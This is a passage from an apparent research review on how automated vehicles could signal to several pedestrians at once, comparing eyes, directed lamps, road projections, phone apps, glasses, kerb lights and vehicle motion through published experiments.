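A car could have several pairs of eyes, one for pedestrian A and another for pedestrian C. No published experiment appears to have tested a car with more than one pair, or whether several pedestrians can tell simultaneous gazes apart. Tran and colleagues found 16 experiments up to October 2022 that involved several vehicles or several pedestrians, and none used eyes. Qian and colleagues put up to eight people in front of their car to test its detector, but did not test what those people understood.

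However, if the fault with parallel eyes is that two people could each feel the same pair was looking at them, a single eye may be enough to make someone feel addressed. The Tokyo car already sends a separate command to each eye, so in principle its left eye could follow A while the right followed C. It is hard to guess whether this would look like two gazes or like a broken car.

Extra pairs of eyes would give bystanders more to check. Instead of seeing that a single pair is pointing elsewhere, B would have to check all three pairs before concluding that none is for B, with about two seconds between the start of braking and the car's arrival. People standing close together would be the hardest to address separately, because two pairs would point in almost the same direction. The AV also could not address more people at once than it has pairs of eyes.

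Pedestrians lose sight of the front of the car as it passes, and eyes on its sides would address that problem. The *Analytical Study on the Exposedness of Potential Positions for External Human-Machine Interfaces* describes an earlier project that produced a prototype display for the front doors and the windscreen frame, where eyes could also go. But B most needs to know that the car has detected B and is not stopping for B, and the crossing code has no expression for that. Side eyes that looked at B would signal that B can cross, and if they looked away, B would learn nothing that the front eyes hadn't already shown.

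### Lamps that shine in one direction

A directed signal lamp is not limited to a single gaze, because it sends light only to the person it is meant for. The lamp contains many narrow light sources, or channels, behind lenses that confine each one to its own slice of the view. The AV works out the direction of A and switches on the channel that covers it. A sees the lamp lit, while B, who is outside the beam, sees it dark. Lighthouses called sector lights similarly show ships a different colour depending on whether they are on the safe route.

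Several channels can be on at once, so the AV can signal to A and C and leave B out, or it could show B a different signal. Because only the intended people see the light, anyone who sees the message is right to believe it, which is also the main advantage of a broadcast display. A can rely on the message without knowing that the lamp is directional.

The beams have to be narrow. A lamp with channels 5° wide needs 36 of them to cover the 180° in front of the car, and each beam is about 1.7 m across at a distance of 20 m. A and B are less than 3° apart when the AV is 20 m from B, so the same beam could reach them both. Channels 2° wide would separate them, but the lamp would need 90. Friends standing shoulder to shoulder would still share a beam, but they would usually need the same message.

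The AV also has to keep the beam on a moving target. When the AV is 5 m from B in the braking example, the direction from the AV to B changes by about 44° a second. A delay of 0.3 seconds, the best that the Tokyo eyes achieved, would leave a beam meant for B about 13° behind. The LEDs can switch far faster than that, so the delay would depend mostly on the detector.

Directed light can also reach people it was not meant for. Dirt or raindrops on the lens scatter it outside the beam, and a shop window or a wet road can reflect it. Strong sunlight can make a lit lamp look unlit, which is the safer mistake if a lit lamp means that the AV is stopping.

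There is little evidence from pedestrians. Tran and colleagues found 16 experiments, only one of which used a signalling light. In that experiment, Dietrich and colleagues used virtual reality and placed another pedestrian on the opposite side of the road. A simulated lamp sends light exactly where the programmer wants it, so virtual reality is poorly suited to finding problems with stray light.

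### Drawing on the road

A projection marks a place on the road. A projector in or near the headlamps throws an image onto the surface ahead, and the rough asphalt scatters the light so that people on all sides can see it. The image may be a zebra crossing, as on the Mercedes-Benz F015, or a line where the AV will stop.

The stopping line shows where the AV will stop, which "Braking" does not. If B sees a line 10 m further down the road, B can tell that the AV will drive past before it stops. The line is equally true for A, B and C, so nobody has to work out whom it is meant for. It would also add to the motion cues that pedestrians already use, by showing the stopping point early.

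A crossing projected in front of pedestrian A is more personal, but it is also more of an instruction. Tran and colleagues cite the risk that people will continue into the next lane when it isn't safe.

Both images are much harder to produce far ahead of the car than close to it. An AV braking at 3 m/s² from 50 km/h needs 32 m to stop, so a stopping line that appears when braking begins has to be projected 32 m ahead. The table assumes a lamp 70 cm above the road with an intensity of 50,000 candela, roughly that of a headlamp on full beam.

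| Distance to the line | Light reaching the road | Shadow behind a 2 cm bump | Shift if the car's nose dips by 0.1° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 270 lux | 15 cm | 6 cm |
| 10 m | 35 lux | 29 cm | 24 cm |
| 32 m | 1 lux | 94 cm | 2.4 m |

Direct sunlight delivers about 100,000 lux and an overcast day perhaps 10,000, so in daytime this line would be invisible even at 5 m. Under street lighting of around 10 lux, the line would be clear at 5 m and very faint at 32 m. A laser can concentrate more light in a thin line, but it has to be safe for anyone who looks into it.

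Uneven roads are a problem because the light arrives almost parallel to the surface. At 32 m, a low bump blocks the light from nearly a metre of road behind it. Braking also tips the car forward, and a tilt of only a tenth of a degree brings the projected line 2.4 m closer to the car. The AV would have to correct for this continuously, or B would see the indicated stopping point move.

The line is even harder to see on a wet road, which acts partly as a mirror, so much of the light bounces forwards, away from the car, and less of it scatters towards people at the side. Drivers notice the same effect when their headlights seem to do little on a rainy night. Light that should show A a line may instead cause glare for someone further down the road. The road surface is also one of the first things that other traffic hides, so when the human-driven car passes, C will probably lose sight of the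 line before losing sight of a roof display.

These problems are less serious if the AV projects only a few metres ahead, after it has slowed down or stopped. *See What I See* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a design for that stage which also deals with the other lane. The AV projects a row of coloured bars across the road. The bar nearest the pedestrian represents the AV's own lane, and bars further away represent further lanes. Green means low risk, yellow caution and red high risk. For other lanes, the bar turned yellow when a vehicle was within 100 m of the crossing and red when one was within 50 m, which is 3.6 seconds away at 50 km/h. If the AV isn't sure that a lane is safe, it has to show that lane as a risk.

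Twenty people in virtual reality stood at a crossing and held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. Up to four vehicles approached, some hidden behind others, and each either yielded or drove through at 50 km/h. Participants saw 22 combinations with no projection, 22 with a projection about the AV alone and 22 with the bars for every lane. The researchers counted a potential collision whenever someone was still holding the button as a vehicle crossed their path.

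Both projections kept potential collisions with the AV to 0.7% of trials. For the other vehicles, the rate stayed below 1.2% with the full set of bars but reached 2.9% in the other conditions. For a small car hidden behind a lorry, it was 2.8% when the AV projected only its own intention and 1.8% when it projected nothing. These rates reflect few events from only 20 people, but the increase is worrying because the AV's signal was correct and still seems to have made people less careful about the car they couldn't see. Participants also kept the other vehicles in view for longer with the full set, although the headset tracked only their heads.

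The bars would suit A and C better than a signal aimed at either of them. Because each bar corresponds to a lane, C would see red for the human-driven car's nearer lane and green for the AV's lane beyond it, and A would see the same bars in the opposite order. The bars would help B less, because B stands outside the marked crossing and could think a green bar applies to the whole lane while the AV is still moving through it.

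Li and colleagues acknowledge that virtual reality leaves out harsh sunlight, and they plan to study how road texture affects legibility. Several AVs projecting at once could cover the road with overlapping bars, unless the cars coordinate by radio. Red and green are also a poor choice for colour-blind people, and a green projection could appear while the traffic light is red.

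## The case for moving the message to phones, glasses or the kerb

Pedestrians need a clear view of the car, or of the road in front of it, to see light bands, artificial eyes and projected lines. If the AV instead sends its message by radio to the phones that A, B and C carry, C can receive it even while the human-driven car is in the way. Each phone can also show something different. A's phone could show "Car stopping before you", B's "Car will pass you first", and C's "Another car in the lane nearest you". Because each message arrives on the pedestrian's own device, nobody has to guess whom it is for.

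In *Save the Smombies*, Holländer, Krüger and Butz (2020) argue for sending the message through a phone app. They point out that many pedestrians are already "smombies" (smartphone zombies), absorbed in their screens as they walk, so a message there can reach people who would never have looked up at the car.

Smart glasses would work much the same way. Lights in the kerb can give A, B and C different messages without any personal device, because each stretch of kerb has its own colour.

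### How a message gets from the car to the phone

The phone first estimates its position, mainly from satellite signals such as GPS. It then compares successive positions to estimate how fast its owner is walking and in which direction. The AV estimates its own position, speed and direction with better equipment.

The car and the phone then exchange this information, either directly or through a server. Ohio State University's *Ohio State teams with Ford to advance pedestrian safety* describes an app that uses Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio, to send a pedestrian's location to nearby drivers who run the same app. *Accelerate the understanding and adoption of VRU protection services enabled by C-V2X* (2023), a report from the connected-vehicle industry association 5GAA, lists a Hamburg project that used a cloud system to monitor movements at junctions and warn people through an app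 when their paths conflicted. A server can combine data from everyone at a junction, but the message takes longer to arrive. Tessier, Merdrignac and colleagues (2025), in *A Mobile Application to Secure Pedestrians Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, reduce the delay with edge computing, which uses servers close to the road instead of in a distant data centre.

Next, software predicts each path a few seconds ahead and checks whether any of them meet. Holländer and colleagues imagine a safety area around every pedestrian and vehicle, whose shape depends on speed and direction. If two areas overlap, both parties get a warning. The phone delivers it with a picture, a sound or a vibration.

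The Ohio State app warns the driver instead. An AV could use the same data without displaying anything. If C's phone reports its position, the AV can slow down before its own sensors have a clear view of C.

### Why a few metres matter

Suppose the road has two lanes, each 3.6 m wide, and A walks at 4.4 km/h with steps of about 70 cm. Suppose also that a phone's position can be off by up to 5 m, which is plausible under open sky but optimistic between tall buildings.

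The error is then wider than a lane. When A is standing at the kerb, the phone could report A as being in a shop doorway or in the far lane. The AV most needs to detect whether A has taken one step into the road, but a step is only a seventh as long as the possible error.

Position errors along the kerb cause a similar problem. A and B stand 10 m apart, so if each phone's position is wrong by 5 m towards the other, both appear to be in the same place. The server then can't determine which of them should receive "Car stopping before you".

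The software can allow for the error, but to reach everyone who is really in the near lane, it has to warn every phone that appears to be within 5 m of that lane. This makes the warning zone 13.6 m wide on a road 7.2 m wide, so people walking along the pavement get warnings too. Holländer and colleagues cite earlier work that, for this reason, found GPS too imprecise for pedestrian safety and proposed combining it with the phone's motion sensors and typical walking patterns.

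Delay adds to the error, because by the time a message arrives, everyone has moved.

| Age of the information | Distance A walks | Distance a car travels at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 12 cm | 1.4 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 61 cm | 6.9 m |
| 1 second | 1.2 m | 13.9 m |

An Australian trial reported by MobileVillage sent up to ten messages a second, which corresponds to the first row. But the total delay also includes the time it takes the phone to update its position, the software to predict a conflict, and the person to notice the warning.

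The car's movement is easier to correct for than the pedestrian's. The car's message can include its speed and planned braking, and its speed can't change much in half a second, whereas a pedestrian who is waiting can start walking in that time. A system that reacts only once A has stepped out may warn A too late, and one that tries to predict the step will sometimes warn people who didn't intend to cross.

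An AV's cameras and laser scanners can usually locate people more accurately than their phones can. A better design might use the AV's sensors to locate people and their phones only to deliver the messages. The AV would then have to match each phone to a person it has detected, and a wrong match would send one person's message to another. For A and B, matching each phone to the nearest person works as long as each phone's reported position is off by less than 5 m. For two people standing 1 m apart, the limit is 50 cm.

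### Passing on the car's message or giving advice

A phone can relay the message the AV would otherwise show on its body, such as "Stopping". This message depends only on the AV's own plan, so the AV can send it without information about other vehicles. An app can instead give independent advice about whether to cross, but this requires information about every vehicle that could reach the pedestrian.

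An app that shows C "Safe to cross", for example, needs data on the human-driven car too. If that car has no transmitter, the AV or a roadside camera has to detect it and send the data to the app.

In *Communicating Awareness and Intent in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018), Mahadevan, Somanath and Sharlin tested relayed messages with ten people in a closed-off part of a car park. A researcher drove a car towards them at 10 km/h, but the participants believed that the two people on board were only collecting data. Participants gave a thumbs-up if they would have crossed. In one design, a loudspeaker on the car announced that the car could see the participant. In another, a phone in the participant's hand played the message.

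Four of the ten participants preferred to hear the message from the car, which they regarded as its source. Five preferred the phone, because traffic noise, distance and other cars playing the same message could make a loudspeaker hard to hear. The experiment suggests that some people care where a message comes from, but not that people generally trust the car more than the phone.

*Increasing Pedestrian Safety Using External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles for Signalling Hazards* (Colley, Li and Rukzio, 2021) tested warnings about approaching traffic with 20 people in virtual reality. The warnings appeared on either a parked AV or the pavement. Average trust was 3.20 for warnings on the vehicle and 2.98 for warnings on the pavement, a small but statistically significant difference.

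Mahadevan and colleagues found less support for vibration. In another design, a face on the car looked at the participant and the phone vibrated when it was safe to cross. Six of the ten participants rated this the least effective of four designs. Five of ten did so in a parallel experiment with a Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter. Some weren't sure whether the phone had vibrated, and others thought they might mistake the vibration for a text message. The face may also have contributed to the low rating.

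One design combined lights beside the road, a spoken message on the phone and a mechanical hand that waved from the car. Participants in the Segway experiment liked it best, and those who missed one signal could use the others. With the car, however, several people found the combination too much, and one felt obliged to wait until the lights, the phone and the hand had all signalled to cross.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Researchers Assessed the Effectiveness of a Smartphone Application* (2022) describes an app designed to help older pedestrians in Iowa. The app gave "safe to cross" alerts and "not safe" warnings through the screen, sound and vibration, and researchers tested it with 66 participants in a virtual street. In another Iowa simulation, described in VRROOM's *Smartphones Could Help Avoid Being Hit By Cars*, the phone sounded a loud warning when a texting pedestrian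 was about to cross dangerously. People heeded the warnings and crossed more safely.

### Testing an app on people who are looking at their phones

Holländer and colleagues designed their app to run on top of whatever the pedestrian is already doing on the phone. They began with four versions. "Bars" coloured the edge of the screen on the side a vehicle was approaching from, red for stop and green if the vehicle would yield. "Traffic Light" showed a small pedestrian signal, "Map" showed nearby vehicles as red or green circles, and "Notify" showed "WALK" or "STOP" in ordinary pop-up notifications.

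Eight people tried these in a pilot study. Six ranked the notifications last, and seven said they would probably ignore them because they already get so many from other apps. The researchers dropped the notifications. They also removed the sound and shortened the vibration to a single 0.2-second pulse, which the phone gave only when the situation changed from safe to unsafe.

In the main experiment, 24 people browsed pictures on a phone while watching videos of a street with a 30 km/h limit. Cars either drove past or began braking 20 m away and stopped 5 m short of the camera. Participants moved a slider to show how willing they were to cross, and the researchers compared its position with what would have been safe at each moment.

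With the app, participants made significantly more safe decisions and reported less mental effort. All 24 said they would use it, and they preferred the bars. According to Holländer's thesis, the screen and vibration worked significantly better together than either alone.

The experiment compared using a phone with the app to using a phone without it. This supports giving the app to people who won't put their phones away, but doesn't show that using the app is as good as watching the road. Every car came from the left, so the experiment barely tested the bars' main advantage. Because the traffic was on video, the app didn't have to locate anybody.

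Holländer concludes that such apps should show only warnings, not instructions, which would rule out the green bar. But if an app shows only warnings, a blank screen could mean that the road is clear, that the phone has lost its connection, or that the approaching car isn't part of the system. A pedestrian used to timely warnings may come to treat a blank screen as permission to cross.

### Trials outdoors

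*V2P Collision Warnings for Distracted Pedestrians* (Certad, Del Re and colleagues, 2025) compared a phone warning with a vehicle's bell on a university walkway in Linz, Austria. A wheeled robot stood in for a tram, which can't steer around people. Ten participants walked diagonally across its path while answering quiz questions on a phone, once with music in their headphones and once without. They got no warning on half of the crossings. On the others, they got a recorded tram bell, an alarm and a message on the phone, or both.

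The researchers measured how much people changed their walking speed once they were in front of the robot. Without headphones, people sped up by an average of 7% to 11% in every condition, even with no warning, and the differences between conditions were not significant. Some said that the robot's motor and wheels were at least as loud as the bell. With headphones, the phone affected how much people changed their speed.

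| Warning, with headphones on | Average change in walking speed |
|---|---|
| None | +2% |
| Bell | −4% |
| Phone | +11% |
| Bell and phone | +9% |

A phone can therefore reach someone who is listening to music, at least if they are already looking at the screen. It is less clear whether the warnings made participants safer, because Certad and colleagues left out crossings where participants stopped to let the robot pass, and stopping may be the best response to a warning. A researcher also triggered each warning by hand, so the trial didn't test whether a phone could locate its owner accurately enough.

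In Bordeaux, the company Eye-Net worked with Renault and the telecommunications company Orange to test the technology on a larger scale, monitoring encounters between cyclists, cars and buses, according to Mobility Engineering's *Making Connections*. Eye-Net says its system detected more than 99% of these encounters. That figure does not measure how often the system would have warned someone who was in no danger. The partners planned a second phase for late 2025, with up to 10,000 people receiving alerts. BriefGlance's *Eye-Net's V2X Collision-Prevention Tech Proves Viable in Large-Scale Bordeaux Trial* reports that they have since completed a large live trial in which buses and cyclists exchanged data.

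Cyclists are an easier case than A, B and C because they are often already on the road, so the system doesn't have to detect the step that takes a pedestrian off the pavement. The French government's *Bordeaux Metropolitan Area* describes a wider programme that includes pedestrians, with nearly 30 connected-road services in one phone app. But neither the Linz experiment nor the Eye-Net trial sent different messages to several pedestrians around the same vehicle.

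### Putting the message in a pair of glasses

Augmented-reality glasses draw images over the wearer's view of the street. One pedestrian could see a green path across the road while another sees a barrier at the kerb until the automated vehicle has passed. Wearers don't have to look down as they would at a phone, and the glasses can mark the vehicle the message is about.

Glasses need the same information as the phone and must also track the direction of the wearer's head. An error of 1° shifts a mark that is 20 m away by about 35 cm. That hardly matters for a label above a car, but a larger error could make a path appear to start in the wrong place.

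Glasses can also reduce the number of messages. Tran and colleagues describe designs that combine the signals of several AVs into one safe corridor, so that the pedestrian doesn't have to check each car. Only two experiments in their review used augmented reality; one showed people still images, and the other took place in virtual reality.

In an online study by Tabone and colleagues, 992 people rated nine augmented-reality designs. The highest-rated designs borrowed familiar elements from traffic or stayed fixed in the wearer's view. The ratings are useful for choosing a design, but they don't measure whether people would wear the glasses or cross more safely with them.

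### Lights in the kerb

*Take It to the Curb* (Holländer, Hoggenmüller and colleagues, 2022) moves the message into the street with "Smart Curbs", whose LEDs glow green where it is safe to cross and red where it isn't. The red stretch moves with each car and extends about 1.5 m beyond it at both ends.

This would suit A, B and C well. B's part of the kerb would stay red while the AV drove past. Once the AV had stopped 2 m short of A, A would be just outside the red stretch, and B could cross behind the AV if nothing was following. All three would see red as long as the human-driven car was a danger, provided sensors in the street detected it.

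Eighteen people tried the design in virtual reality, on a two-lane road with up to four AVs. They also crossed with no signal and with AVs that projected a zebra crossing when they stopped. With the kerb lights, they spent about two seconds less on the road than with no signal. The projections reduced that time by about half a second, which was not statistically significant.

Participants who were shown the kerb lights tended to wait on the pavement until both lanes were clear. Many of those shown the projections stepped out as soon as one car projected a crossing, then had to wait in the first lane for traffic in the second. One participant saw a crossing projected in the far lane and stepped out in front of a car in the near lane, which hit them at a simulated 30 km/h.

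The kerb display had an advantage unrelated to its location, because it used information about every car while each projection relied on only one. Holländer and colleagues considered linking the projections but decided against it, partly because earlier designs had not been linked. The experiment therefore shows the value of combining information about both lanes, and linked projections might do just as well. Researchers have since compared messages on the vehicle, the kerb and glasses using pairs of participants.

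People didn't feel significantly safer with the kerb lights, and some needed time to understand them. In a later task, 11 participants drew walking routes on pictures of busier streets. They finished about 11 seconds sooner with the kerb lights than with the projections, and their routes were more alike. Two said they liked being able to concentrate on the kerb instead of the cars, which is dangerous if the system fails.

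### What happens when the equipment is missing or wrong

Some people don't have a phone, and others leave it at home or let the battery run out, which continuous positioning and radio messages make more likely. Supporters can reply that phone messages are an addition, since an AV has to stop for anyone it detects, whether or not that person has received a message. That argument holds only if the AV drives just as cautiously around people without a working phone. If its software came to rely on a signal from every pedestrian, those people would be at greater risk.

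Colley, Li and Rukzio think phone messages are useful only when the phone is already in use, because people can mistake a vibration for a text and may have turned the sound off. But everyone in Holländer's pilot study thought vibration would be enough even when they weren't using the phone. They may have disagreed with Mahadevan's participants partly because the vibration was strong, since two people in the pilot found it too aggressive. A distinctive pattern might help, but people would have to learn it, and they would start to ignore it if false alarms were frequent.

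A phone can reach people who can't see a display at all. C2SMART, a transport research centre at New York University, recruited people with vision disabilities for street tests of an app called PED-SIG. C2SMART's director, Kaan Ozbay, expects older people and those with impaired vision to benefit most from connected-vehicle warnings. A phone can also speak its message privately and in the owner's language, which a loudspeaker on a car can't do for everybody at once.

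Distraction is a stronger objection for sighted users. An app that makes it safer to look at a screen may encourage people to keep looking at it. Holländer's app reduces the problem by showing only a thin bar to people who are already using their phones. A warning could also blank the screen so that they look up. But two of the app's designers, Holländer and Butz, later worked on the kerb lights, and the paper on those lights lists avoiding phone use in dangerous traffic as an advantage.

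Privacy depends on which way the data flows. If phones report to a server, its operator can learn where everyone walks. The AV could instead broadcast its position and planned stopping point, and each phone could work out what this means for its owner without transmitting anything. But the AV would then get no early notice of C behind the other car. Only one of the 54 papers that Tran and colleagues reviewed raised privacy as a problem with several pedestrians, so designers have done little to resolve this trade-off.

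Phones seem a cheap option because most people already own one. Connecting the cars is harder, and Colley, Li and Rukzio consider it unrealistic to assume that every vehicle in mixed traffic can communicate with an app. AVs could fill some of the gaps by reporting the older cars they detect.

Kerb lights need LEDs and sensors along the street, a network that receives the cars' planned routes, and maintenance. Holländer and colleagues suggest that separate spotlights might replace a continuous strip. A city could begin with a few busy streets. The lights would also need a pattern or a change in brightness for colour-blind people, whom the experiment excluded.

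Responsibility for a mistake is easiest to assign when the phone only relays the AV's message. If the phone shows "Stopping" and the AV drives on, the vehicle's operator is probably at fault. When the phone gives its own advice, more parties may be responsible. If C's phone shows "Safe to cross" and the human-driven car hits C, the phone may have put C in the wrong place, the network may have delivered an old message, or the AV may have failed to report the other car. That car's driver may also have been at fault. A company can reduce its legal risk by sending only warnings, but someone who relied on a warning that never came could still bring a claim.

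## The case that the vehicle's motion is enough

A car with no added display has no panel or radio link that can fail, and no message that B could mistake for an invitation. People who would leave displays off agree that pedestrians need to know what an AV will do, but think pedestrians can already tell from its speed and distance, as long as it brakes early and clearly.

Moore, Currano and colleagues (2019), in *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the car's motion itself as an eHMI and suggest it may be enough for routine encounters. Nobody has to learn what braking means, and anyone who can see the car can see whether it is slowing. Motion also always matches what the car is doing, whereas a faulty light can pulse on a car that isn't braking.

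*Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) scores a car's braking with the same questionnaire it uses for displays. For braking, answers to questions about the display refer to the whole left and right sides of the car, because people can see its motion best from there. The paper also notes that earlier research found displays shorten a crossing by about a second, which may not justify the cost of fitting them.

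Engineers can make braking easier for pedestrians to read. *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (Lau, Jipp and Oehl, 2022) cites one study in which pedestrians set off sooner when an automated vehicle braked defensively, and another in which people recognised braking faster when it was harder. A car that starts to brake early can brake gently, but people take longer to notice gentle braking.

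### Walking in front of a car with no driver

Wizard-of-Oz studies provide the best evidence for this position. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver in a car-seat costume and sent the car around the Stanford University campus. They filmed 67 people, 49 at a car park exit where pedestrians had priority and 18 at a roundabout busy with cyclists. Of the 30 people they interviewed, 26 thought the car was driving itself.

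Only two of the 67 clearly avoided passing in front of the car. Both did so on the second day, when the driver approached faster, braked later and, after stopping, briefly moved forward again just as someone was about to cross. Some pedestrians hesitated or looked for a driver when this happened. The restart contradicted what the stop had led people to expect, so a car's motion can mislead people about what it will do next, even though it always shows what the car is doing now.

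Moore and colleagues drove a similar car through everyday traffic without any explicit signals. Some pedestrians were surprised and others did not notice that it seemed driverless, but all crossed in front of it.

Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *On face value*, compared a car with and without displays at the University of Nottingham. One display showed a face with the words "I'm giving way", another showed a car symbol with "Giving way", and a third showed only a moving light that suggested an eye. The researchers coded the behaviour of 520 pedestrians, 99 of whom met the car with no display. Four people crossed behind the car, only one of them when it had no display. In every condition, more than 80% of pedestrians kept their pace as they crossed.

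Sixty-four people also answered a survey. Of the 43 who had been waiting to cross, 17 had noticed a display before they decided, and 10 said it had influenced them. When the researchers asked what information had mattered most, 69% of answers named the car's speed or distance and 16% named the display. People took an average of 8.5 seconds to cross in front of the face, compared with 7.6 seconds with no display, and looked at the car for a second longer. Large and colleagues put this down to curiosity.

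Both campuses made crossing easy. Three of the four Nottingham sites were zebra crossings, the speed limit was 20 mph, and the car gave way to everyone. The Stanford car had stickers identifying it as autonomous, and many people in that part of California are interested in such technology. The results show that people can manage without a display where they already expect a car to stop, but A, B and C are on a road with no rule that would lead them to expect this.

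The Nottingham pedestrians also wanted future AVs to communicate through more than their motion. When asked what an AV should communicate, they gave 35 answers, 25 of which named a gesture, a light, a sound or some other explicit signal. On the road, 63 people made hand gestures at the car, mostly to thank it.

### Disagreement and distraction

De Winter and Dodou (2022) wrote *External human–machine interfaces: Gimmick or necessity?* after hearing fellow researchers dismiss eHMIs as a gimmick. The paper sets out three arguments against eHMIs and five in favour. One argument against them is that pedestrians rely on the vehicle's motion, often can't see the driver anyway, and cross safely in front of today's cars without special displays.

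Another argument against displays is that designers can't agree on what to show. A 2018 ISO document says almost nothing about how a visual signal should look, beyond asking for consistency with existing vehicle interfaces. Researchers disagree about whether to use text at all. Many recommend cyan lights because cyan is neither red nor green, but people can confuse some shades of it with green. De Winter and Dodou consider it conceivable that the field will never resolve these problems, in which case it may be best to have no display. Disagreement alone is a weak reason to give up on displays, though, because regulators could settle many of these choices by picking one design.

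The remaining argument against displays is that they may do harm by distracting or confusing people, or by leading them to rely on displays too much. De Winter and Dodou point out that researchers have mostly tested displays online or in virtual reality, where there is little else to look at. In one trial on busy city streets, pedestrians often did not notice the light strip on the car. In another, they looked at the car no more often when it had a display. People have also mistaken display lights for sensors. These trials suggest that a display may be less useful on a real street than in online or virtual-reality tests, but they don't show that displays are distracting, since people ignored them.

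### Slow cars and stationary cars

The main weakness of motion is that it becomes harder to interpret as a car slows down. A car approaching at a steady 50 km/h is plainly not yielding, but one rolling at 10 km/h may be stopping, looking for a parking space or waiting for a gap in traffic.

De Winter and Dodou use this to defend the importance of eye contact. In the online experiment described earlier, a driver's gaze had no effect when the car was too far away for people to see where the driver was looking, and people would not cross in front of a car that was driving off, whatever the driver's gaze. Gaze had a strong effect when the car was slowing down or waiting. Another study found that pedestrians in a car park looked at the driver in 65% of encounters. When they didn't look, the driver was more likely to slow down without coming to a complete stop.

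When a car is stationary, pedestrians have no braking to watch. Suppose the AV is standing 2 m from A's path. A takes about three seconds to walk across the AV's 3.6 m lane. If the AV pulled away at a gentle 1.5 m/s², it would reach A's path in 1.6 seconds. An AV that has detected A shouldn't pull away, but A can't tell whether a stationary AV has detected anyone.

People also misjudge moving cars. De Winter and Dodou cite an analysis of 56 crashes at European junctions involving pedestrians or cyclists. In 36 of them, the pedestrian or cyclist saw the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming that the driver had seen them. These crashes show that implicit communication can fail, but not that a display would have prevented them. De Winter and Dodou accept that an AV that reliably detects people and slows down could also be a solution.

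One possible remedy is to make the motion more expressive. In an experiment with 1,104 people, an animated car shifted sideways within its lane to show whether it would stop. People were slightly more likely to expect it to stop when it moved towards them, but few understood the signal. Many thought the car was avoiding them or had made a mistake. People would have to learn signals like these, just as they would have to learn what a light means.

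An eHMI can also give information that motion can't, such as whether the car is driving itself and whether it has detected someone. In one virtual-reality experiment, an AV answered a pedestrian's hand gesture with the message "I SEE YOU", and people stopped gesturing sooner because they knew the AV had understood. Braking is a less clear reply because the car may be braking for somebody else.

### Showing a stop before the car brakes

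Supporters of displays can also argue that an AV should do better than a human driver. An AV has often planned a stop before it starts to brake, and a display can show that plan. De Winter and Dodou call the resulting improvement "superhuman performance".

They illustrate it with a virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, in which participants held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. The AV always began to brake 35 m away and stopped 7.5 m away. Its display switched to "yielding" at 50, 35 or 20 m. Every display made people feel safe sooner than motion alone did, and the gain was largest when the display changed at 50 m, before the AV began to brake.

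Even after braking starts, its effect takes time to show, whereas a lamp can change at once. After half a second, a car braking at 3 m/s² is only 38 cm behind where it would have been without braking, and after a full second it is 1.5 m behind. A pedestrian who sees the car almost head-on has to judge the braking from how fast the car's image grows.

An AV without a display could instead start braking at 50 m, which would give the pedestrian an early cue but slow the passengers' journey. A display avoids that delay, but pedestrians have to trust it while the car is still travelling at full speed. The early signal is most useful before the car brakes, but a false signal would also be most dangerous then, because pedestrians have no braking to check it against.

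De Winter and Dodou also argue for displays on the grounds that people want them. That is a good reason to expect the public to accept displays, but it is weak evidence that displays improve decisions. In De Clercq's experiment, 23 of 28 participants ranked having no display as the worst option. In another trial, 102 vehicles at an airport carried front brake lights for three and a half months, and the 197 staff who gave feedback reported positive experiences more often than negative ones. When researchers interviewed 30 pedestrians who had met an automated shuttle with a display, 17 called external communication necessary, 8 called it helpful but unnecessary, and 5 saw no need for it. Yet 14 of the 30 said the display had made no difference to how well they understood or could predict the shuttle.

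### Testing motion and displays together

To measure how much a display adds, researchers need to vary both the display and the braking. Lau and colleagues did this online with 149 people, who watched videos of an AV approaching at 30 km/h in a shared space. The AV was a small car or a bus, and its light band was off, steady or pulsing. The researchers had told participants that a steady band meant the vehicle was automated and a pulsing band meant it would yield.

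In half of the videos, the AV began to brake 25 m away and had slowed to 2 km/h at 11 m, where the video ended. In the other half, it kept going at 30 km/h to the same point. The pulse also began at 25 m, so it gave no earlier warning than the braking. When the AV didn't brake, the pulse was false. Participants rated their willingness to cross from 1 to 7.

| Light band | Small AV, braking | Small AV, not braking | Bus, braking | Bus, not braking |
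|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 3.96 | 1.89 | 3.78 | 1.66 |
| Steady | 4.17 | 2.22 | 4.17 | 1.89 |
| Pulsing | 5.75 | 3.55 | 5.67 | 3.54 |

Vehicle size mattered little, although people found the bus more threatening. Braking raised willingness to cross by about two points. The pulse raised it by almost as much, whether or not the AV was braking, so people were nearly as willing to cross in front of a small AV that pulsed without braking as in front of one that braked with no light. When the video of the false pulse ended, the AV was 1.3 seconds away from them.

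In the study by Lau and colleagues, people who were more willing to cross in front of an AV that pulsed its light without yielding also tended to say that the light had helped them decide. The researchers had expected people to rely on the vehicle's motion when it didn't yield. They excluded 29 people who had not noticed any change in the motion or were unsure about it, which suggests that braking is easy to miss on video.

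According to Lau and colleagues' summary of *Communicating the intention of an automated vehicle to pedestrians* (Dey, Matviienko and colleagues, 2021), participants met a real car with a light display at a crossing without signals. When the display contradicted the car's movement, people relied mainly on the movement. Gentle braking at 2.4 m/s², from 45 m away to a stop at 5 m, worked well in combination with a display that showed what the car intended to do.

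The results of the two experiments may differ because a real car is more frightening than a video, and because Lau and colleagues chose braking and an end point that would leave people uncertain. Motion still mattered in their experiment, because willingness was about two points lower when the pulse was false than when it was true. But it would be unsafe to assume that pedestrians will always notice when a display is wrong.

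When braking is clear, a display seems to add much less. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment with automated shuttles that slowed visibly when they yielded. On most measures, people behaved much the same with and without a display, although they took slightly more backward steps when it was on. Each participant completed 12 trials, so repetition may also have made the display less noticeable. The result suggests that clear braking can work even in shared spaces, which are often described as places where motion is ambiguous.

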